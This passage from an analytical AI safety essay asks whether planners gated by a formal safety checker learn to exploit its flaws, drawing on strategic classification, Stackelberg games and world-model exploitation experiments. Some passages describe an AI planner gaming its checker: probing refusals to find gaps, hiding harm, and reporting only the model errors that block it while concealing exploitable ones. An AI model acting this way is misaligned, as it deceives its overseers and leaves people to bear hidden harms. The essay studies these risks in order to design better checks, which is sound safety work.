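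The sceptic distinguished an unfamiliar environment from one that somebody has chosen to fool the agent. In a merely unfamiliar place, methods that used to produce diamonds won't suddenly produce liemonds. The agent can also look up what diamonds are or visit a jeweller, and most of what it learns will lead it towards real ones. Each real diamond it finds then reinforces the methods that led to it. This is plausible if the agent starts out looking for diamonds, but it gives less protection if a little experimentation would turn up liemonds.

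The proponent and the sceptic also disagreed about continued training. The proponent imagined an agent that finds a flaw about every 100 training steps. Human feedback then takes about 50 steps to correct the value function. The agent stops using that flaw, but nothing penalises its habit of trying strange tricks, and the habit is rewarded again when the agent finds another flaw about 50 steps later. The sceptic answered that ordinary diamond-making is rewarded all the time, so it should gradually displace a habit that is rewarded only occasionally.

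The sceptic also expected agents to keep updating their values after deployment. The proponent accepted this if people can judge the results, but warned against training the planner further while nobody corrects the value function. For example, if the value function slightly overrates blue diamonds, the planner may learn to prefer blue, and then paint its diamonds blue when it finds paint.

In a related discussion about learned rewards, one researcher suggested that enough rounds of correction would produce a robust reward model, provided the human judges can't be fooled, and another partly agreed. That condition would often fail for a gate, because a plan that exploits a loophole may do harm that people don't notice or trace back to the plan.

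### Turner's two children

Alex Turner, who led the work on the theorem about keeping options open, thinks people should avoid the problem by not building agents that optimise an evaluator's verdict. In the design he objects to, an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high score. Such an actor has a reason to look for anything that fools the grader, whether its task is to satisfy all human values or just to move a strawberry. Turner doesn't object to using a grader in training, only to the trained agent having a high score as its aim.

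He illustrates this with a mother whose child misbehaves at school. She can make the child care about working hard and behaving well ("value-child"), or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well ("evaluation-child"). At first both children study. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he builds a better model of his mother's judgement, including its mistakes. She has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher marks to plans that involve the teacher, so evaluation-child spends more time around the teacher. Eventually he discovers that drawing certain symbols in sequence on a blackboard while tilting his head makes his model of her return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child never looks for this, because it has nothing to do with working hard.

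Turner's follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that an agent's values direct its search, so the search does not optimize against them. These values don't need perfect definitions, just as a person can like sweets without being able to define a sweet perfectly. An agent that can think about its own reasoning will also try to avoid anything that might exploit flaws in its values, because that would stop it from getting what it wants.

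One critic replied that the comparison is unfair because Turner considers only how the finished agent makes decisions. People first have to train that agent, and using a flawed grader to instil its values can cause similar problems. The mother may reward value-child for looking busy, and he may grow up valuing that. Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res) made a related objection to Turner's proposal for training an agent to want diamonds. He doubted that training would produce a desire for diamonds at all. Even if it did, he expected the agent's other learned desires to matter too, so its preferred outcome would probably involve filling the universe with something other than diamond.

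Another reader asked whether the actor-and-grader design would be acceptable if nobody could supply the search with plans designed to fool the grader. Turner's essay considers several such repairs, including making the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter. He argues that this won't help much because judging a plan is easier than writing one only if the writer isn't trying to deceive the judge. He is about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against intelligence at the actor's level, and about 90% confident of this even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

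### A checker that the planner doesn't share

A gate for Guaranteed Safe AI differs from the evaluators in this debate because it is separate from the planner's values. Suppose the diamond-making agent wants real diamonds and has no interest in liemonds, as the sceptic hoped. The richest deposit lies under a hillside above a village, and the agent's plans must pass a gate whose safety specification forbids any plan that risks causing a landslide there.

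The agent could mine somewhere else or reinforce the slope. But if the checking model ignores groundwater, the agent could also dig where the model wrongly predicts that the slope will hold. It would then get real diamonds while the villagers bear the risk, whereas fooling its own concept of a diamond would only get it fakes. The sceptic's main reason for thinking that an agent won't look for flaws therefore doesn't apply to flaws in the checking model.

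The proponent's argument doesn't apply unchanged either. The agent only has to reach the pass mark, so it doesn't need an equivalent of evaluation-child's symbols on the blackboard. A mining plan that does just enough to pass may look quite ordinary.

| | The planner's own evaluator | An external checker |
|---|---|---|
| What a planner that wants diamonds gets from a flaw | Fakes | Real diamonds, with possible harm to others |
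| The score it needs | The highest, if its aim is a high score | Enough to pass |
| What it gains by reporting a flaw | A better chance of real diamonds | Nothing, if the flaw lets useful plans through |

In the last row's case, a planner could seem cooperative and still be misleading. It would have a good reason to tell engineers when the model predicts landslides that wouldn't happen, because those errors block its plans, but no such reason to mention the groundwater. If engineers relied on its reports, the errors left in the model would be even more likely to be ones the planner can use.

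Even value-child would learn which questions his mother asks, and prepare answers to them, if he needed her signature to enter a science competition. This can be honest, since the easiest way to satisfy her may be to make the trip there safe. Likewise, a planner needs to understand the gate to write good plans that pass, and the same understanding would help it find loopholes. Value-child might not mislead his mother because he cares about honesty or shares her concern for his safety. Similarly, a planner that shared the purpose of the safety specification would want the gate to be accurate. But people use a gate because they can't be sure that the planner has such values.

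*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) separately rates a main system's ability and its incentive to exploit the "helper" systems that developers use to align it. By these subjective ratings, a system trained by imitation has a medium ability but a low incentive, while a system that developers examine with auditing tools has a low ability but a medium incentive. All the approaches carry at least some risk, and many carry a high risk. A gate resembles an auditing tool, but the planner's incentive is probably stronger, because the planner can't act until its plan passes. The planner's ability to exploit the gate depends partly on how much it learns about the checker.

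### How training could teach a planner to exploit the gate

If the sceptic is right that agents mostly think in ways that training has rewarded, it matters a great deal whether training rewards getting plans past the evaluator. Defenders of Turner's view accept this. They say an agent rewarded for making a diamond grader produce high scores would have learned tricks for dealing with that grader, and would readily come up with plans such as studying how it works.

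Rewarding a planner for plans that pass can teach it to rely on flaws in the world model that checks them. Suppose a planner relies on a flaw in one attempt in 1,000, and those plans pass 90% of the time. Its other plans are careful and pass 20% of the time. If developers repeatedly train it to imitate its own passing plans, the odds that it relies on a flaw rise 4.5-fold in each round. After five rounds, it relies on a flaw in about 65% of its attempts. If both kinds of plan passed equally often, the rate would stay at one in 1,000.

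Engineers would presumably fix some flaws, as in the proponent's story about continued training. With the timings in that story, some flaw is open about half the time. If looking for flaws leads to a pass 90% of the time while one is open, and never otherwise, it succeeds about 45% of the time overall. That is better than a careful method that succeeds 20% of the time, but worse than one that succeeds 60% of the time. The sceptic's hope that honest work will displace tricks is therefore more realistic when the gate passes most safe plans. A very conservative gate may have fewer flaws, but it also rejects more honest plans, which strengthens the incentive to find the remaining flaws.

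*Repeated attempts after refusal.* Suppose each plan a planner submits has a 10% chance of passing because it is safe and a 0.1% chance of passing because of a flaw in the evaluator. If the planner keeps submitting plans until one passes, that plan will have passed because of a flaw about 1% of the time. But some tasks have no safe solution, so a plan can pass only because of a flaw. At 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts at such a task have a 63% chance of getting at least one plan through. If developers reward persistence on these tasks, they reward only plans that exploit flaws. A long series of refusals is some evidence that a task has no safe solution and that people should abandon it.

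An explanation of why a plan failed can give the planner much more information than a bare refusal, which gives it at most one bit. If exactly one of 1,000 features of a plan caused the refusal, the planner could find it with about ten well-chosen submissions, each testing half of the remaining features. An explanation could identify it immediately. Engineers have good reason to provide explanations, since a planner that learns its slope is too steep can make it shallower. But if hundreds of explanations mention slope and rainfall and none mentions groundwater, the planner may guess that the world model leaves groundwater out. Within a single task, this only gives the planner information. Using that information becomes a habit if developers train the planner on many tasks where doing so raises its reward.

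Developers could keep the gate's verdicts out of training, but they would probably still use them to choose between planners. A company that tests 16 versions and keeps the one whose plans pass most often applies up to four bits of selection for passing the gate, even if no version was ever rewarded for passing. This is little selection compared with training, but the company may repeat it with every new generation of planners. A planner that has never encountered this gate may also have encountered many other automatic checks, such as the tests developers use to grade code. If it learned from those checks that studying the test is a good way to pass, it may treat the gate the same way.

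## Game models of a planner that responds to a fixed checker

A planner that has learned to study how its plans are checked will choose plans with the checker's rule in mind, and the people who set that rule can try to anticipate this. Game theorists model the situation as a *Stackelberg game*. The leader, here the people who set the rule, commits to a rule. The follower, here the planner, sees the rule and does whatever suits it best. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible rule and picks the rule that gives the leader the best result.

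People who use a gate commit to a checking model, a safety specification and a threshold before the planner submits a plan. These games assume that the follower has a motive to respond to the rule, but researchers dispute whether planners do. If a planner has such a motive, the games show what people need to know to choose a good rule.

### Strategic classification

Much of the machine learning research on these games builds on the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents could buy books that nobody in the house would read.

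The leader, called the Jury, publishes a classifier f that accepts or rejects each possible application. The follower, called the Contestant, has true features x but may present y instead, at a cost of c(x, y). If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the Contestant picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). The Jury wants its verdict on y to match the correct verdict on x.

For example, suppose that applicants with a true score above 10 are acceptable. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 for each unit of score faked, so nobody gains by faking 2 or more units. With a pass mark of 10, everyone above 8 passes. With a pass mark of 12, only the acceptable applicants pass. An applicant at 11 fakes one unit, while an applicant at 9 would have to fake three and doesn't.

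The Jury sets the correct pass mark only if it is right about the cost of faking. If faking costs k per unit, applicants can profitably add up to 1/k units, so the correct pass mark is 10 + 1/k.

| Real cost of faking one unit | Who passes a mark of 12 | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone above 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | Everyone above 10 | 12 |
| 0.1 | Everyone above 2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | Everyone | 110 |

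Hardt and colleagues' main result is that the Jury can efficiently learn a rule that is almost as accurate as possible if it knows the cost function and the costs are *separable*. Roughly, this means every application has a price, and changing one application into another costs the difference, or nothing if the new one is cheaper. Books fit this description, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and giving them away is free. Applicants can switch between applications with the same price at no cost, so the Jury gains nothing by treating those applications differently. The best rule is then a single threshold on price, which the Jury can find from labelled examples.

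*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that separable costs require moving between any two applications to be free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even a close approximation to the best rule is NP-hard to find, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also treats finding the best overall rule as computationally intractable, and defines a weaker, local optimum.

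### When the leader misjudges the costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, consider a leader that must commit to a single rule without knowing the follower's costs. The rule is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. They prove that if the leader's estimate of the costs is even slightly wrong, then for some populations a rule that would be perfect under the estimated costs does no better than a coin toss under the real ones.

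Those populations are contrived, but misjudging the costs can still add almost 50 percentage points to the error rate in a more natural case, with two bell-shaped groups of applicants and many features. This is a bad sign for a gate, because an engineering plan has far more features than a loan application.

Hardt and colleagues had more encouraging results with spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method beat a standard classifier even when their model of the spammers' costs was substantially wrong. But these results come from only one data set, and the researchers chose which modelling errors to test, whereas a planner that had learned how the checker works would search for the error that helped it most.

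Assuming a low cost of faking to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because acceptable applicants have to respond to the rule too. If the leader assumes that faking costs 0.1 per unit, it sets the mark at 20. If faking really costs 0.5, only applicants above 18 pass, so the rule rejects the acceptable applicants between 10 and 18.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead minimise the worst-case error over a set of plausible costs, much as a verifier with a credal set considers every model in the set. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 30 and faking costs either 0.1 or 0.5. The best pass mark is then 16, which misjudges 13% of applicants whichever cost is correct. If wrongly accepting someone is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, the best pass mark rises to about 19.3. The leader can protect itself against not knowing the costs, but it misjudges considerably more applicants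 than it would if it knew them.

### From applicants to plans

The elements of the game correspond to those of a gate roughly as follows:

| Strategic classification | Gate |
|---|---|
| Jury | The people who set up the gate |
| Published rule f | Checking model, safety specification and threshold |
| Contestant | Planner |
| True features x | The plan the planner would choose if there were no gate |
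| Presented features y | The plan it submits |
| Value of acceptance | What the planner gains if people carry out its plan |
| Cost c(x, y) | What the planner's goal loses by the change, plus the effort of finding y |
| Correct verdict | Whether the plan really meets the safety specification |

Making the gate's threshold stricter to leave a margin for hidden harm is like raising the pass mark from 10 to 12. This works if more harm is harder for the planner to hide. But a planner that knows of a large error in the world model may be able to hide a lot of harm as easily as a little. In the example, k would then be close to zero and no practical pass mark would be high enough. The claim that the danger grows with the planner's capability means here that k falls as planners improve.

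Hardt and colleagues apply the result about separable costs to spam. They assume that a spammer who alters a message, for instance by removing a link to malware, loses only some of the message's usefulness. The best filter then accepts any message that would be of little enough use to a spammer. By the same logic, if a planner loses only profit when it alters a plan, the checker should reject plans that are too profitable. That might catch plans that exploit loopholes, but it would also reject the best honest ones.

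The game matches plan checking least well in how the Jury treats changes. The Jury judges the applicant's original features and treats every change as a disguise, whereas people who run a gate care about the plan they will carry out. If the planner responds to the rule by making its plan safer, the gate has worked as intended.

### Different goals aren't always opposite goals

A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Early work on spam filters often assumed that the filter and the spammer were playing such a game, so the filter had to prepare for the most damaging emails anyone could send. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that this assumption is usually too pessimistic. A fraudster wants to make money, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking legitimate messages, and these goals aren't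 exact opposites.

In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the provider publishes a filter, and the sender then alters its emails, trying to get them through while changing them as little as possible. They trained filters on samples of 400 emails and tested them on later emails from four collections. Their best filter based on the more realistic model, in which the sender has its own goal, was significantly more accurate than the worst-case filter in 48 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 9. The worst-case filter still usually beat standard methods that ignored the sender.

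The gain came mainly from modelling the sender's goal. A filter based on a game in which both sides move at once did almost as well as the best Stackelberg filter, losing 16 comparisons and winning 14. The Stackelberg game also predicted that senders would alter spam much more than legitimate email, because sender and recipient both want legitimate email to arrive. At one setting, it predicted that senders would add or delete about 32 words in each spam message and 3 in each legitimate one.

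For a gate, a worst-case rule can refuse plans that would be safe in the hands of the actual planner. Suppose a factory planner has three options:

| Plan | Value to the planner | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| New process, run steadily | 5 | 5 |
| New process, run so hard that a pipe bursts | 1 | −10 |
| Old process | 2 | 1 |

The old process always passes. The checking model doesn't distinguish between the two versions of the new process, so people must either pass both or refuse both. Refusing both gives them 1, while the worst possible result of passing both is −10, so a worst-case analysis favors refusing. But if people passed both, an informed planner would run the new process steadily out of self-interest, and people would get 5.

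The answer depends on the planner. If a burst pipe is worth 6 to the planner, people are right to refuse. A model-bound planner can't tell the two versions apart either, and a random choice between them gives people −2.5 on average. If people think the planner prefers the burst with probability p and otherwise prefers the steady version, passing the new process is worth 5 − 15p on average, which is better than the old process if p is below about 27%.

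When several responses are equally good for the follower, Brückner and Scheffer assume that it picks the one that is worst for the leader. For a planner, this means assuming the worst about every harm its goal ignores. This assumption is safe, but too strict if the planner breaks ties at random.

### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish two ways to respond to a rule. A response is *improvement* if it causes a positive change in what the leader cares about, and *gaming* if it changes the prediction but not the underlying fact. A factory planner that makes the river cleaner by fitting a filter is improving, while one that switches to an equally dirty process whose emissions the model underestimates is gaming.

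To reward only improvement, the leader has to know which changes cause real benefits. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites earlier work showing that learning to do this always involves a substantial causal inference problem. This is close to circular for a gate, because if people had the correct causal model, they would use it as the checking model, and the planner would have much less to game.

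Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, show that no reward based on an agent's measured features will induce the desired effort if the agent can improve those features by moving effort from the desired activity to an undesired one.

Suppose an hour of engineering lowers a plan's predicted emissions by 1 unit, and an hour of searching for errors in the model lowers them by 3. A planner that needs a reduction of 12 units can do twelve hours of engineering or four hours of searching. Changing the threshold changes both times in proportion, so searching is still faster. To make engineering faster, people would have to change the rates, by correcting the errors that are easiest to find or measuring something else. If an hour of searching lowered predicted emissions by only half a unit, the planner would do the engineering without any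 special incentive.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, agents always try to raise their scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to a pass/fail gate, because its agents only try to pass with a reasonably high probability. These agents may also be uncertain about the classifier or about which features affect which. But an informed planner may be less uncertain than the people who built the world model.

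### The cost to honest applicants

Rules that compensate for faking also burden applicants who deserve to pass. With a mark of 12, an applicant whose true score is 10.5 has to fake 1.5 units, at a cost of 0.75, only because others might fake too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the *social burden* as the minimum cost for an acceptable applicant to pass, averaged over all acceptable applicants. The paper shows that a leader has to trade accuracy against this burden.

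Suppose acceptable applicants are spread evenly between 10 and 30. If faking costs 0.5 per unit and the mark is 12, a tenth of them have to fake, and the burden averages 0.05. If faking costs 0.1 per unit and the mark is 20, half of them have to fake, and the burden averages 0.25. Both rules are perfectly accurate, but the burden is five times as large when faking costs less.

Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), count only what applicants actually spend. Their measure differs from the social burden when applicants give up. If the mark is 20 and faking costs 0.5 per point, the applicant at 10.5 would have to spend 4.75 to pass, so it spends nothing and fails. Only the social burden includes that 4.75. This makes the social burden more useful for a gate, because one of the main drawbacks of a strict gate is that the planner never submits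 some safe plans.

### Why a leader might choose at random

If the follower can prepare for any fixed rule, the leader may do better by drawing a rule at random for each decision. Suppose two checking models have different gaps. A planner gains 1 if it gets a loophole plan through, and loses 0.6 by preparing a plan for one particular gap. If people always use the same model, the planner's net gain is 0.4. If they toss a coin to choose the model after the planner submits its plan, its expected net gain is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it does better not to prepare one.

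Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed one, since a leader can always put all the probability on a single rule. They also claim that randomising is strictly better if the best fixed rules still make errors and at least two of them have no best response in common.

The proof of the second claim assumes that the follower's best response is the one that causes the leader the most errors. This is reasonable if all the applicants are cheats, but acceptable applicants may also have to adjust to pass. If such an applicant had the resources to prepare for either rule alone, but not for a coin toss between them, randomising would drive it away and make the leader less accurate. So the two conditions aren't sufficient in general.

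Requiring a plan to pass both checking models would always stop the loophole plans in the example. Randomising is mainly useful when that would reject too many good plans or take too much computing. Suppose people can run a detailed simulation for only one plan in ten, chosen at random. An honest plan is worth 100 to the planner, and a loophole plan is worth 105 unless the simulation catches it, in which case the planner gets nothing. The loophole plan is then worth 94.5 on average, so the planner prefers the honest one. If the loophole plan were worth 120, it would average 108 and the planner would choose it. Random checks also fail to deter loophole plans if the planner can resubmit a refused plan without penalty.

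Randomising differs from secrecy because the planner can know the probabilities. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable, since information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its verdicts. Geary and Gouk cite work showing that hiding a classifier can make it much less accurate.

### The policy and the world model as players

In the games so far, the rule stays fixed while the follower responds. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a world model and uses it to improve its behaviour, so the model can also change in response. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) treats this as a game between two players. The policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward in the learned model, while the model player looks for the model that best predicts what happens when that policy runs in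 the real world.

Improving the policy leads it into new situations where the model may be inaccurate, even though neither player, the policy or the model, is hostile. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that if each player does nearly as well as it can given what the other does, the model accurately predicts the policy's performance. The policy is then also close to the best possible, except to the extent that the model mispredicts where the best policy would lead.

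This suggests that the model player would correct errors that a policy often exploited, because the resulting data would reveal them. But the theorem concerns average error, so it offers little protection against a policy that causes a disaster in one run in a million.

The researchers compared several ways to play the game on four robot tasks. When both players made large changes at once, learning was unstable. When one changed slowly and the other responded fully, the system learned all four tasks efficiently. There are two versions of this arrangement:

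- The model leads. The system fully optimises a policy for the current model, tries the policy out, and then improves the model a little. When the researchers moved a robot arm's targets halfway through training, this version adapted faster.
- The policy leads. The system refits the model to the current policy's recent data, then changes the policy a little. When the researchers changed the length of the arm, this version recovered faster.

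An ordinary gate is more like the first version, because people fix the model and the planner optimises fully against it. The second version is probably safer for a gate, because each new plan stays close to situations that people have just observed. But both versions require running the policy in the real world every round, even when it exploits the model's errors.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car's model needn't be accurate about how the car could tumble and crash, because a good policy will avoid those situations. A gate's model can be vague about what happens during a crash too, but it has to be right about which plans could lead to one.

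*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) considers systems that learn from a fixed set of data, without trying actions in the environment. Leading methods produced policies that did much worse when the researchers added a little noise to the environment. The paper sets up a game in which the policy leads and the world model follows as its opponent. The follower is the model that makes the policy do worst, chosen from all the models that fit the data well enough.

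They prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of a comparison policy. The limit holds if the true dynamics are among the models considered, and it is useful only if the data cover the situations the comparison policy would reach. They report better results than earlier methods on twelve noisy simulated-robot tasks and three tasks in controlling fusion plasma. They also criticise an earlier method, RAMBO, for treating the interaction as a symmetric zero-sum game, which they say often made RAMBO too cautious.

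Developers could train a planner this way to avoid relying on parts of the model with little data behind them. That should reduce goal-driven selection of errors, but only if developers control what the planner maximises. A planner with a different goal would still search for ways around the pessimistic model.

Chen and colleagues also warn against adapting a model in the opposite direction, to increase the policy's predicted rewards. Without new data, the model can then drift away from reality. People who repeatedly loosen a checking model so that it passes more plans run the same risk.

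### What the games leave out

The Jury learns from examples for which it knows the correct verdict. People can usually tell whether an email is spam, but they may have to carry out a loophole plan to learn the correct verdict on it.

The games also require a description of the planner's goal. A set of plausible goals helps if it includes the real one. If people know nothing about the planner's goal, the set has to include one exactly opposed to their own, and the analysis again becomes the worst-case one that Brückner and Scheffer wanted to avoid.

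Even if people know the planner's goal, they have to compare all the plans it could submit to find its best response. In strategic classification, the possible applications are usually combinations of known features, but a planner can write plans that nobody has thought of. People can therefore find only the best response among the plans they have considered, and the planner may have a better one.

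Many methods for dealing with unknown followers rely on repeated play, in which the leader tries a rule, sees how followers respond and adjusts it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that these methods limit the total error over many rounds but guarantee nothing about any single round. This may be acceptable for a spam filter that lets through 20 bad emails while it learns, but a gate that lets a laboratory make one pathogen may do irreversible harm. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's one-shot method avoids this problem, but only when the rule is linear and the set of costs it considers includes the true one.

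Repeated play can also mislead people when they face a single planner instead of many applicants. An applicant who applies only once has no reason to pass up a loophole. A planner that submits every plan might pass up small loopholes for years, until people conclude that gaming the checker takes it a lot of effort and relax the threshold. It could then exploit a large loophole.

Finally, people can lead only if they keep to their rule. Suppose the gate refuses the only plan the planner will submit, and people would rather carry out that plan than have none. If they relax the threshold to let it through, they are responding to the planner's commitment, so the planner has become the leader.

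## What has been seen in systems that optimise against models and graders

Game models require an assumption about how a planner will respond to its checker, but researchers have also recorded what happens when real systems optimise against learned simulators, game-playing networks and test scorers. These results are relevant to premise 2, that a planner's choices concentrate on the plans a flawed checker wrongly passes. They can't show that a sound gate would fail, because none of those simulators, networks or scorers was a sound formal model.

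### A controller trained inside a learned game

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network on recordings of random play to imitate a scene from the video game *Doom*, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained a controller entirely inside the network's version of the game and scored it by how many time steps it survived, up to 2,100. To solve the task, a controller has to average more than 750 steps over 100 attempts in the real game.

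In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that in some runs kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the controller's movements could make it vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that nothing like this happens in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the learned game less predictable by raising the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the network's predictions. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

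| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller almost always survived to the end of the learned game but did no better than random play in the real one. Raising the temperature added noise, which made it unreliable to exploit flaws in the learned game, so the controller had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, much like a checking model with a safety margin. At 1.30, the extra difficulty reduced the controller's score in the real game by about a third.

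The scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best setting. People who run a gate could tune a margin in the same way only if they could accept some plans failing.

An evolutionary algorithm selected the controllers that survived longest, and nothing in the process represented the difference between the learned game and the real one. But the controller had access to the network's hidden states, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see the game engine's memory. They think this made exploits easier to find.

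The controller was also very simple. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a longer version of the paper, reports that the controller for a companion car-racing task has 867 adjustable numbers, while the world model has about 4.8 million. This supports a remark in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the adversary may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process".

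### Plans that get worse with more search

Recent world models are much better, but planners still exploit them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on three publicly released models that predict the visual result of a sequence of actions. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. A common method draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator to compare its actual result with the prediction.

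In one task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. Across 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted results improved throughout. By round 30, the planner was failing 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, including two that lost none. Longer searches often made plans worse, but the effect depended on the model and the task.

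This selection was also goal-driven. The optimizer's curse helps to explain the decline, because a longer search also finds more plans that the model overrates. In the room task, the researchers traced the bad plans to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. The planner had no information about this ordinary data error, but its search still found plans that exploited it.

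Extra planning on a single decision can be enough to make a task fail. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) compares two runs of a block-pushing task that differ only in how many times the planner updated its plan for one decision. The run with four updates succeeded, while the run with twelve failed even though its plan had a better predicted score.

#### Failures that more search could fix

Some planners fail because they miss a good plan, rather than because they are drawn to an error in the model. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined failures of similar planners and checked whether the model rated a plan known to work above the planner's recorded candidates. In a block-pushing task, it rated the known plan above every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures.

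The results were different for a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, where the model never rated the known solution above the planner's own candidates. Jia and colleagues measured how well the scoring rule separated successes from failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.94 when applied to what really happened and 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions.

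Model quality seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers lowered the numerical precision of the block-pushing models, the failures changed from missed solutions to overrated plans. They also derived a bound under simplifying assumptions, including a fixed set of N candidates and errors unrelated to the plans' real results. If the errors vary by about σ from plan to plan, the chosen plan's expected real cost is at most 2σ√(2 log N) above the best available. Adding candidates therefore does little harm when σ is small compared with the difference between good and bad plans.

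The two papers' accounts of the task with two rooms can both be correct, because a model can overrate a bad plan and still rate a good one higher. Jia and colleagues attributed 19 of 25 failures on a task of this type to missed solutions, but those failures may also have involved overrated plans.

In all these experiments, the planner optimised the model's own prediction of success. A planner whose plans are only checked by the model optimises its own goal and just needs its plans to pass, so these failure rates don't apply to it directly. They are most relevant when the planner gets its forecasts from the checking model, or when people ask for the plan with the highest predicted safety.

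### Penalties for doubtful predictions

A common remedy discourages plans that rely on parts of the model supported by little data. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, describes three such methods from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. MOReL divides situations into known and unknown ones and penalises any plan that enters an unknown one. COMBO makes the system's estimates of future reward more cautious without measuring uncertainty explicitly.

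MOPO and MOReL can help only if the model's errors occur where these methods flag it as uncertain or the situation as unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues found that errors often occurred elsewhere. The distance between a plan's predicted end and the training data was no better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones. In the room task, all but one of the failed plans that the model wrongly predicted would succeed had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) likewise says that optimisation can concentrate on rare errors even if some optimised plans stay within the training distribution.

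Keeping the planned actions within the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% in the room task. But in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. This is a reason for caution about Skalse's proposal to prove safety only within the range of the training data.

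Tian and colleagues had more success with a different penalty:

1. The world model predicts the states that a plan's actions will lead to.
2. A small separate network, trained on real recordings, works backwards from those states to estimate the actions.
3. The planner marks the plan down if the estimate doesn't match the actions it planned.

Their models predict only one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions connect the same two states, so the network estimates only the sum of the five. With this penalty, success in the room task rose from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% of a model retrained on corrected labels. For another planner and model, success rose from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

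These gains apply to a goal-driven planner. Tian and colleagues note that attackers have bypassed defences for image classifiers with attacks designed to defeat those defences, so a strategic planner might also find plans that pass the extra check.

Another remedy is to keep plans close to behaviour that people already trust, as a quantilizer does. *Back on Track* (2026) searches for improvements near the actions of an existing policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it. Jia and colleagues went further on the robot-arm tasks and did not use the model at all. Averaging 30 similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. When a model's errors are large, using it to choose even among sensible plans can give worse results than not using it.

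### Random and error-seeking opponents in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, measured the difference between coming across a model's errors by chance and searching for them. They trained 24 small language models on lists of chess moves and tested whether each had learned the rules. The models trained on the largest data sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

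The researchers then had each model play 1,000 games against several opponents, starting from positions ten moves into its training games. Every opponent made only legal moves, and succeeded if the model replied with an illegal one. One opponent moved at random, so its selection was blind. Another chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. This is a very pure form of strategic selection, because the opponent had both the real rules and the model's probabilities.

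| Model and starting position | Random opponent succeeds | Error-seeking opponent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
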